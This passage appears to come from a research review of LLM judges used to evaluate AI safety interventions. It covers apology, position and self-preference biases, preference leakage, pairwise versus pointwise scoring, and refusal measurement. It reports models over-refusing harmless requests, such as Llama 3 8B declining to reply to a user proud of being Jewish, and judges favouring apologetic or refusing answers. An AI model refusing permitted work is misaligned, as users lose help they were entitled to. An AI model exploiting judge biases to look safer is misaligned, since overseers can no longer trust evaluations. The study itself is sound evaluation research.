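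The researchers tested five superficial changes, which they call artifacts:

- an apology before the answer, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this";
- a fake authoritative source;
- a closing offer of further help;
- a longer rewording with the same meaning;
- a swap in the order of the two answers.

None of the changes removes any harmful content. An answer that apologizes and then gives ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory still promotes it.

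They used two tests. In the first, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy of the same answer, and the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the altered version's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of all comparisons. In the second, the judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how far the win rate moved when they altered all of one model's answers. For position, a positive number means the judge favoured the first answer, and a negative number the second.

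| Judge | Apology, same answer | Apology, two models | Position, same answer | Position, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 1 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −1 | −16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
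| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 0 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 |

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant report that an apology can skew a judge's preferences by up to 98%, though the highest value in their table is 97, for GPT-4 Turbo. With ties counted as half, a skew of 97 is a win rate of about 98.5% for apologetic answers that are no safer. The effect shrinks to 15 points or less when the answers come from different models, because real differences between the answers then also affect the judgment.

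An intervention can fall anywhere between these two tests. A light edit that taught a model to apologize and then answer as before would produce pairs like those in the first test, and some of these judges would score it as a nearly perfect improvement in safety. An intervention that also changed the answers would gain less from the apology.

Position bias showed the opposite pattern in most judges. GPT-4o showed no position bias when comparing an answer with itself, but when the answers came from different models, their order moved its win rates by 15 points. So a test on identical answers, like Soumik's, can miss most of a judge's position bias.

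The other three changes mattered less. Extra length, added by Command R (one of the judges), moved win rates by at most 2 points, usually downwards, so the length bias that Soumik found in judgments of quality may be much weaker in judgments of safety. Closing offers of help had almost no effect on win rates. Fake sources lowered them by up to 8 points, which may be partly justified, since an invented citation arguably makes misinformation worse.

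Agreement with human labels poorly predicted which judges would resist these changes. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, 71%, but strongly favoured apologies. Command R Plus tied for the lowest, 62%, and was almost unaffected by them. If most safe answers in the labelled data contain an apology, a judge can reach high agreement by favouring apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation.

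### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25 points higher. They considered their data too limited to establish a bias.

The main difficulty in measuring self-preference is that a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues avoid this by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same model's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, 7.6 points more than the 54.4% they got from judges in the other three families. Yi's answers were weaker, getting 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, but the excess was the same. Across the four families, the excess ranged from 3.4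 to 8.4 points. The swap rule probably hides some of this preference, because it turns every reversed verdict into a tie.

Familiarity may partly explain why judges prefer answers from their own model family. On average, the judges assigned each word or word fragment in those answers about twice the probability they assigned in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to their statistical model, the estimated effect of shared family fell by 61%. They do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

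Other studies disagree about how common self-preference is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared pairs of equally good answers and found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, 9 favoured the other answer and 3 were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the models that most favoured their own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own.

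The choice of comparison may account for some of this disagreement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge often errs on questions that are hard for it, whoever wrote the answers. The study therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

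There is also some evidence of self-preference in safety judgments. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family. This estimate comes from a regression on 7,489 single-answer verdicts that controls for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate.

When a judge compares a model with its own baseline, self-preference should largely cancel because both answers come from the same model family. It doesn't cancel when the judge's family also produced the training data. Engineers often have a strong LLM write the safe answers for fine-tuning and then use the same LLM as the judge. Fine-tuning teaches the model that LLM's style, so the judge's self-preference favors the fine-tuned model over the baseline.

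Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned two smaller models separately on each set of answers. All three LLMs then judged these "student" models against one another. The leakage score is calculated for a pair of judges. It measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 10 points, or 20%. The final score averages these percentages over the two judges' students.

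For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6%. With GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero, so leakage does not affect every combination. It also depended on how closely the judge was related to the LLM that had written the data, and on the training method:

| Relation or training method (GPT-4o and Gemini) | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model wrote the data and judged, fine-tuning | 23.6% |
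| Same model chose between answers and judged, DPO | 5.2% |
| Judge from the same family and series, fine-tuning | 8.9% |
| Judge from the same family but an older series, fine-tuning | 2.8% |

The gap between fine-tuning and DPO could distort a comparison between two interventions. If one team fine-tunes on answers that GPT-4o wrote and another trains with DPO on GPT-4o's choices between answers, a GPT-4o judge may favour the first team's model for reasons unrelated to safety.

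The judges did not recognize their own students' answers much better than chance, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Style and formatting seem to account for much of the difference. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge from 17.5% to 9.0%.

In a separate test on human-labelled pairs, GPT-4 wrongly chose its student models' answers more often than it wrongly rejected them, by 17.8 percentage points. Neither paraphrasing (18.7 points) nor changing the prompt (18.3) reduced this gap, but adjusting the verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3. A simpler precaution is to use a judge from a model family that had no part in producing the training data.

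### Panels of judges

Using several judges might cancel out their individual biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels that decided by majority vote: the larger models from each family, the smaller ones, and a "strong" panel of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose the strong panel partly because Llama's bias towards the first answer was similar in size to Claude's bias towards the second.

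The strong panel was much less sensitive to superficial changes than most single judges, and it outperformed the other two panels. It agreed with the human labels 70% of the time, about as often as the best single judge. But apologies and position still affected its verdicts. The results may also somewhat overstate the panel's performance, since the researchers chose its three members after seeing how they performed on the same tests.

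A majority vote can cancel biases that point in opposite directions, but most of the judges in the study favoured apologies, and voting preserves a bias that most members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effectively independent votes is

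$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, their errors had a correlation of 0.44, so the nine votes were worth about two independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent votes. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

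Judges from different companies still made similar errors. In Kohli's main test, where judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with about 67.5% for the average judge, so voting is still useful to researchers who have no labels to identify the best judge.

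The choice of judges on a panel can also change which model wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four model families with panels in which one judge belonged to the same family as one of the competing models, and 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes changed. If an intervention trains a model on LLM-written answers, a balanced panel should therefore also exclude the family of the LLM that wrote them.

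## Scoring answers alone or comparing them, with the same judge

Researchers can have one judge score answers one at a time and then compare the same answers in pairs. This shows how much the format alone contributes to a disagreement between the flagged rate and the win rate.

### Irrelevant changes to an answer

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight judges, a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families, score answers alone and compare them in pairs. Pointwise scores ran from 1 to 7. Pairwise verdicts combined the results from both orders and could be ties. The researchers then rewrote answers to add one of three features that should not affect the verdict: assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (longer and more complex wording) or sycophancy (a flattering or overly agreeable tone).

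The first of their two datasets had 400 prompts adapted from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check. Each prompt asked a question, such as how to pay taxes, and set three formatting rules, such as a number of paragraphs or a list of required keywords. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three rules, then rewrote them to add one of the features. The judge's prompt asked only about the formatting, so the correct verdict on an answer and its rewritten copy was a tie.

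The second dataset was MT-Bench, where no program can check which answer is better. The researchers first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then had a language model rewrite the losing answer without changing its facts, and counted how often the judge's preference switched to the rewritten answer.

| Judge | Verdicts flipped, pairwise | Verdicts flipped, pointwise | Ties on equally good answers, pairwise | Ties on equally good answers, pointwise |
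|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% of pointwise ones. The three features had almost the same effect, and the large judges' verdicts flipped no less often than the small ones'. Some flips may be justified, because a more courteous answer to an MT-Bench question might be better. The ties are clearer evidence because tone has nothing to do with formatting. The judges could have declared a tie in the pairwise format, but they almost never did.

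Tripathi and colleagues also paired answers that followed every formatting rule with answers that broke one, two or three of them. Judging in either format usually identified the better answer. When they made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when that answer broke only one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed. Finally, they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive. These models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and less in one based on single scores.

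### Why comparison magnifies small differences

A judge that scores a single answer has to weigh all its qualities and place it on a scale. When comparing two answers, the judge can ignore everything they have in common. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) treats this as an advantage because showing two answers that differ only in whether they meet a criterion isolates the feature that matters. However, the comparison will isolate tone instead if that is the only difference between the answers.

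A win rate can exaggerate a small difference because it counts wins without measuring their size. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 7, rounding to a whole number, and an assertive tone adds 0.1 points before rounding. If the unrounded scores are evenly spread, the assertive version of an answer gets a higher score than the original in 10% of pairs and the same score in the other 90%. The average score rises by 0.1 points, which few people would consider important. If the same judge compared the two versions directly, without random errors or ties, it would prefer the assertive one every time, giving it a win rate of 100%.

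*The Coin Flip Judge?* found a similar mismatch between scores and verdicts with ordinary answers. Two OpenAI judges scored 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, and the answers in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet when the judges compared the answers, they regularly picked winners. On the median question, only 4% to 6% of repeated verdicts went against the majority, so many of these preferences were stable. The paper takes the mismatch as a sign that comparison can overstate differences in quality, but some of the differences may have been real and the scores too coarse to show them.

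### Whether single scores are robust or only coarse

Coarse scores probably explain part of the robustness that Tripathi and colleagues found. In the example above, rounding hides the bias in 90% of pairs, which is about the share of pointwise ties in their experiment. They calculated each score by averaging the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the judge's probability for each number. Two such averages would almost never be equal, so the ties presumably come from rounding.

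The scale also stops at 7. The answers in the matched pairs followed every formatting rule, and a judge that gave the original a 7 could not score the assertive copy higher. Rounding to whole numbers may also have reduced the number of flips. If two answers score 6 and 5, the lower one must gain two points to win, whereas a small effect can reverse a slight preference in a direct comparison.

Other studies show how much information coarse scores lose. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored answers from 1 to 5. It gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher score 50.1% of the time and gave both answers the same score 42.5% of the time. When the scores differed, the preferred answer had the higher score in about 87% of pairs. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that a judge comparing two answers may prefer the one it had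 scored lower, and attributes this mainly to the information lost on a five-point scale.

A longer scale does not necessarily help. When Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs, it gave both answers the same score 59.8% of the time but declared a tie in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. In 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, one answer was better according to the dataset's reference labels. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones. A tie was the right verdict for the matched answers in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, but here GPT-5 could detect a real difference in most of the pairs it had scored equally.

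When scoring answers one at a time, the judges still gave the higher score to the answer that followed the formatting rules, even when the other was more assertive. Coarseness therefore can't fully explain why tone had less effect on single scores, because it would also have hidden the broken formatting rules. Relative to a real difference in quality, tone seems to have mattered less in single scores than in comparisons. This is the best evidence that the pointwise format is more robust, although it covers only two judges, one irrelevant feature and one kind of quality.

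### Position bias in single scores

Scoring answers one at a time has its own biases. Judges often choose each score from a rubric that describes what the scores mean, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this is a multiple-choice question. They tested six open-weight judges on four datasets of chat answers, stories and summaries, rearranging the rubric so that each score appeared equally often in each position. On a five-point rubric, a judge with no position bias would pick each position about 20% of the time.

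On the summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. Even with two options, Gemma 3 27B's average bias was equivalent to picking the same position about 59% of the time, which is a concern for judges that label answers as harmful or harmless. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores, shifting one judge's average by up to 0.80 points out of 5.

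This bias usually distorts a test of an intervention less than position bias in comparisons does. One model's answer has to come first in a comparison, but when scoring answers alone, a researcher can use the same rubric in the same order for both models, so a constant shift in the scores cancels out.

The effect varied from answer to answer, however. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, first with the usual order of scores and then with an average over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since an average over ten orders can separate two answers that both got a 4 in the usual order. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%, because the judge made nearly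 the same choice each time.

### Subtle effects of steering

The case for comparing answers is strongest when an intervention changes them only slightly. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered models to emphasize one of four values when answering questions about climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or obligations to future generations. DeepSeek-Chat compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and decided which put more emphasis on a given value. The steered answers won 55% to 65% of these comparisons. When the same judge scored the emphasis in each answer separately, from 0 to 10, the strength of the steering explained less than 3% of the variation in scores ($R^2 < 0.03$).

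Pan and colleagues conclude that single scores lacked the resolution to detect the effect. But the two results are closer than they look, because $R^2$ and win rates are on very different scales. Suppose half the answers are steered, the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. If the judge prefers whichever answer would score higher, then

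$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad R^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win rate of 60% corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.03, and 55% to less than 0.01. An $R^2$ below 0.03 is therefore roughly what one would expect from many of these effects even if scoring lost no information. With 200 answers in each group, an $R^2$ of 0.03 would also be very unlikely to arise by chance.

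Differences between questions can also hide an effect on scores. Answers to a question about pollution in poor neighbourhoods are likely to mention social justice with or without steering. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. A researcher can remove this variation by subtracting the baseline's score from the changed model's score on each prompt before averaging. This gives one benefit of comparison without showing the judge both answers at once.

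Single scores did detect a larger change in Pan and colleagues' work. When the researchers told a model to write as someone who cared about a particular value, such as an advocate for environmental justice, emphasis on that value rose by an average of 2.2 points out of 10.

The comparisons might have reflected an irrelevant change, such as a more opinionated tone. Pan and colleagues tested for this by also asking the judge about the three values they were not steering towards. They compared ordinary steering with a corrected version designed to keep steering towards one value from affecting the others.

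| Model and method | Win rate on the intended value | Average win rate on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary steering | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, corrected steering | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary steering | 59.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, corrected steering | 65.0% | 57.8% |

On Qwen, most of the effect of ordinary steering was not specific to the targeted value. The steered answers had a 59.6% win rate on that value, which alone would make the steering look successful, but they won almost as often on values the researchers had not targeted. An easy way to detect this in any pairwise test is to ask also about a property that the intervention should not change.

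People who labelled 240 of the Llama comparisons supported the judge's overall finding. With corrected steering, they chose the steered answer for 33% of questions about the intended value and 14% of questions about other values. Individual verdicts were much less reliable. When the researchers varied the wording of the question to the judge, corrected steering's share of wins over ordinary steering ranged from 40% to 66% on 50 comparisons selected to be balanced. DeepSeek and GPT-4o agreed on only 59% of individual comparisons, yet their estimates of the gap between the intended value and other values, for corrected steering on Llama, were almost identical (15.3 and 15.4 percentage points). Comparison can therefore detect a subtle effect across hundreds of answers, even when individual verdicts are unreliable.

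### When both formats give the same answer

With large effects, the choice of format matters less. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion through steering (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*). GPT-OSS-120B scored the answers from 0 to 100. The instruction to be dishonest reduced the honesty score from 93 to 24, and three steering methods raised it to between 62 and 77. Compassion fell from 81 to 25 and recovered to between 71 and 78.

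To check that these results did not depend on scoring answers one at a time, Herbster and colleagues had the same judge compare answers from different steering strengths and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts. The resulting ranking closely matched the one from single scores for all three methods and both traits, although the pairwise prompt also asked about coherence, which the judge had scored separately before. This agreement is reassuring, but it was likely because a recovery of 40 or 50 points is obvious in either format. The check does not show that the formats would agree about an intervention that moved honesty by two points.

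### Matching the format to the intervention

Whether to score answers alone or compare them depends on how large an intervention's effect is and how much it changes the style of the answers. Light steering and small weight edits often have subtle effects and leave most of the wording unchanged. Comparison suits them well because there are few irrelevant differences to affect the judge's choice. The question given to the judge should still name the specific property that the intervention targets.

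Fine-tuning on safety examples is more likely to change tone and length along with content, and preference optimization can do the same. For these interventions, scoring each answer alone is safer than comparing answers, even when the comparisons have the usual corrections for position and length, because those corrections do not remove the judge's preference for a confident or flattering tone. Scoring answers alone will probably miss small improvements, but researchers can detect more of them by using unrounded scores and subtracting the baseline's score on each prompt.

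Whether tone is a distraction depends on the aim of the intervention. If engineers want a chat model to insult its users less, a more polite tone is the improvement, and a judge that notices small differences in politeness is useful. If they want the model to stop giving instructions for fraud, politeness is irrelevant, and a pairwise judge may reward the more courteous of two equally dangerous answers.

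The hardest interventions to evaluate are those that change a model's style a lot but its harmfulness only a little. A new training set might give a model a very different style while reducing its harmful answers from 3% to 2%. Single scores may be too coarse to detect the improvement, and a pairwise judge may respond mainly to the new style. Rewriting both models' answers in the same style before comparing them would reduce this effect, but it could also remove or soften harmful details, so people would need to check a sample of the rewritten answers against the originals.

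## Refusals as a test case

Many safety interventions work largely by making a model refuse more requests. Whether a refusal is right depends on the request, and neither the flagged rate nor the win rate reliably separates justified refusals from refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal).

### A perfect score for refusing everything

A model that replies "I can't help with that" to every prompt will have a flagged rate of about zero, the same as a model whose answers are harmless and useful.

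The flagged rate also can't distinguish careful from indiscriminate refusal. Suppose a baseline model gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests, and two interventions each lower the flagged rate to 10%. One teaches the model to recognize and refuse half of the harmful requests it used to answer. The other makes it refuse half of all requests at random, including harmless ones such as requests for recipes.

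Real models differ in this way too. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had LLM judges label answers from 21 open-weight models as refusals, safe answers or unsafe answers. These are four of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless requests that sound dangerous:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
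| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen and Llama score almost the same in the last column, but Llama refuses about 14 times as many harmless requests. Airavata refuses two fifths of the harmless requests and still answers more than a tenth of the harmful ones unsafely. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. The study compares different models, not one model before and after a change, so it doesn't show that an intervention can cut harm without increasing over-refusal.

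Refusals can also hide unequal treatment. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, for example how they would feel about renting a room to such a person. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, on 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of prompts about what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

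The researchers then gave all 154 refusals to seven scoring tools. The toxicity classifier toxic-bert flagged none of them. A Llama judge that looked for bias flagged 14% of the refusals in the first set and 9% in the second. Without the refusals, this judge flagged answers about North Koreans in the first set 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 2.03, so the model looked fairer because it had refused to answer about one group more often. A tool that scores one answer at a time cannot detect this difference in refusal rates, so researchers have to count the refusals for each group.

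### How users and LLM judges vote on refusals

A win rate does at least penalize a refusal when the judge prefers the other answer, but how often that happens depends on the judge. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared users' votes on Chatbot Arena with the verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on the same answers. Pasch kept only the 49,938 pairs from single-question conversations, partly to exclude longer ones in which users might have tried to get around a refusal.

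Pasch found the refusals with a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model, and trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers. It sorts answers into five types with 88% accuracy. An ethical refusal cites harm, law or morality, while a technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to current news. Ethical and technical disclaimers mention the same concerns but still answer at least part of the question. Everything else is a standard answer.

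Both LLM judges used the general comparison prompt from Zheng and colleagues and could declare a tie. The first three columns of figures show how often each type of answer won outright. The last three, calculated from Pasch's results, count each tie as half a win.

| Type of answer | Users, wins | GPT-4o, wins | Llama, wins | Users, ties as half | GPT-4o, ties as half | Llama, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
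| Standard | 36% | 46% | 50% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o judged them as when users did. Counting only outright wins exaggerates the gap, because users declared far more ties than the LLM judges did. When ties count as half a win, ethical refusals scored 12 points higher with GPT-4o than with users, and 6 points higher with Llama than with users. For technical refusals, GPT-4o's scores were close to users' scores, and Llama's were lower. Users rated ethical refusals lowest, while both LLM judges rated technical refusals lowest.

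Pasch also ran regressions that control for each answer's length and similarity to the prompt, and for whether the opposing answer was a refusal. If ties count as half a win, an ethical refusal lowers a model's estimated win rate by about 30 percentage points when users judge, 9 when GPT-4o judges and 20 when Llama judges. A technical refusal lowers it by about 18, 19 and 27 points, respectively. Users' penalty for ethical refusals is larger in the regressions than in the table, perhaps because both models often refused the same prompt and users then called a tie.

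The classifier mislabels about one answer in eight, but the same labels apply to all three evaluators. The errors are therefore more likely to obscure differences between the evaluators than to create them.

### Biased judges or unfair users

Pasch calls the gap a moderation bias. Developers train models such as GPT-4o to refuse unsafe requests, and a judge with that training may treat even an unhelpful refusal as a sign of good behaviour. The judges' tendency to favour apologetic wording may contribute, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because technical refusals often include apologies too and got no such advantage. If the judges are biased, training on their verdicts could produce models that refuse more than users want, and the same judges would score those models well.

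The other possibility is that users undervalue justified refusals. On Chatbot Arena, the voter is the person whose request the model refused. Someone who asked for a phishing email has a reason to vote against a refusal, and the people who would have received the email have no vote.

Other studies suggest that people's ratings are a poor guide to whether a refusal was right. The user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found its reply, while the user's intent explained about 0.04%. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, so some of the dislike was about how the model refused.

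In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 recent models and found that most usually justified their refusals on ethical grounds, the type of refusal that users in Pasch's data liked least.

Users' behaviour gives a more mixed picture than their votes. Because models generate text with some randomness, a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared such conversations to estimate whether a refusal makes people less likely to send another message. The estimates were precise for 13 combinations of a model and a source of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. The analysis covers only prompts that a moderation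 tool rated as at least slightly risky, and a user leaving after failing to get dangerous instructions is not evidence that the refusal was bad.

Pasch's study doesn't settle which explanation is right, and Pasch explicitly avoids taking a side, because the study lacks information on whether each refused request was harmful. If the judges were more generous than users only on harmful requests, they would be crediting justified refusals, but if they were just as generous on harmless ones, they would be rewarding over-refusal.

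### What the judge is asked

A researcher can avoid some of this ambiguity by not asking a judge which answer is better overall. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, ran two separate comparisons with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. One prompt asked which answer was more harmful or toxic. The other asked which was better and told the judge to try not to consider safety. For each comparison they calculated

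$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

This score runs from −100% to 100%, with 0 for an even result. It equals twice the usual win rate minus one, so a score of 60% corresponds to a win rate of 80%.

The two prompts can give opposite results for the same refusals. Suppose a baseline model complies with 70 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the other 30, while an edited model refuses all 100. If asked about harm, a judge that follows its instructions exactly will prefer the edited model in 70 cases and declare 30 ties, for a score of 70%. If asked to ignore safety, it will prefer the baseline's 70 detailed answers, for a score of −70%. If asked generally which answer is better, it could give a score anywhere between these, depending on how much weight it gives to safety.

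Yi and colleagues started with an uncensored 7-billion-parameter model and made it safer with DPO. Fine-tuning it on ordinary tasks then weakened its safety, which they restored by merging weights. On 110 harmful questions, the harmlessness score against the uncensored model was 76% after DPO. It fell to an average of 37% after the ordinary fine-tuning and rose to 77% with the better version of the merge. These scores correspond to win rates of about 88%, 69% and 89%.

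They report that the model trained with DPO also scored well on helpfulness, and that the repaired models generally came within 10% of its score. This is surprising, since the test used harmful questions and the judge was supposed to ignore safety. It may be because the refusals were informative. For example, when asked how to make methamphetamine, a repaired model declined and suggested a website about safe disposal. But the judge may also have failed to ignore safety, a problem similar to the one Alloula and colleagues found with new definitions of safety.

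Neither comparison measures over-refusal, because both used only harmful questions. Yi and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics, code and language tasks. Those tests would detect a model that refused everything, but not one that refused harmless questions only when they were about drugs or weapons.

Sometimes the judge itself refuses to rate an item. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to rate a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another rated all of them. Rewording the prompt could change whether a judge answered. If researchers drop the unrated items, they are likely to lose the most sensitive ones, which matter most for a safety intervention.

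### How the mix of prompts decides the winner

Even with a fixed judge and fixed instructions, the win rate depends on how many of the test prompts are harmful. Suppose an edited model wins 90% of comparisons on harmful prompts, because it refuses where its baseline complied, and 46% on ordinary prompts. If a share $h$ of the prompts is harmful, then

$$\text{win rate} = 0.90\,h + 0.46\,(1-h)$$

| Share of harmful prompts | Edited model's win rate |
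|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 68.0% |
| 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 5% | 48.2% |
| 1% | 46.4% |

The edited model wins easily on a test such as AdvBench, where every prompt is harmful, and narrowly loses on one where 5% of prompts are harmful. Both results are accurate for their mix of prompts, so two research teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same edit.

The 46% win rate on ordinary prompts could also hide a serious fault. If the edited model refused 8% of ordinary requests, lost all of those comparisons and won half of the rest, its win rate would be exactly 46%. Slightly duller writing in every answer could produce the same number. Only the first problem would call for less refusal training, but the win rate alone doesn't show which one the model has.

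In everyday use, extra refusals can lower a win rate too little to notice. Ethical refusals made up 2.6% of the answers in Pasch's data. If an intervention turned another 2.6% of answers into ethical refusals, the penalties estimated above would lower the overall win rate by about 0.8 percentage points when users judge and 0.2 points when GPT-4o does. On 1,000 prompts, either change would be smaller than the standard error of the win rate.

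### Over-refusal as a third measure

An over-refusal test measures this directly. Researchers give the model harmless prompts, usually ones that resemble dangerous requests, and count the refusals:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts refused}}{\text{harmless prompts}}$$

The two best-known sets are XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts written by hand, and OR-Bench, which has more than 80,000 generated automatically. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) follows a typical procedure, using 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. An LLM labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Both kinds of refusal count, and the reported figure is the average of the refusal rates on the two sets.

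Such tests find some absurd refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Llama 3 8B declined to reply on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory.

Refusals are easier to label than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges from different model families agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. The main difficulty is an answer that both refuses and complies. In the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which government bodies from several countries ran in ten languages, some answers opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. The exercise therefore recorded separately whether an answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

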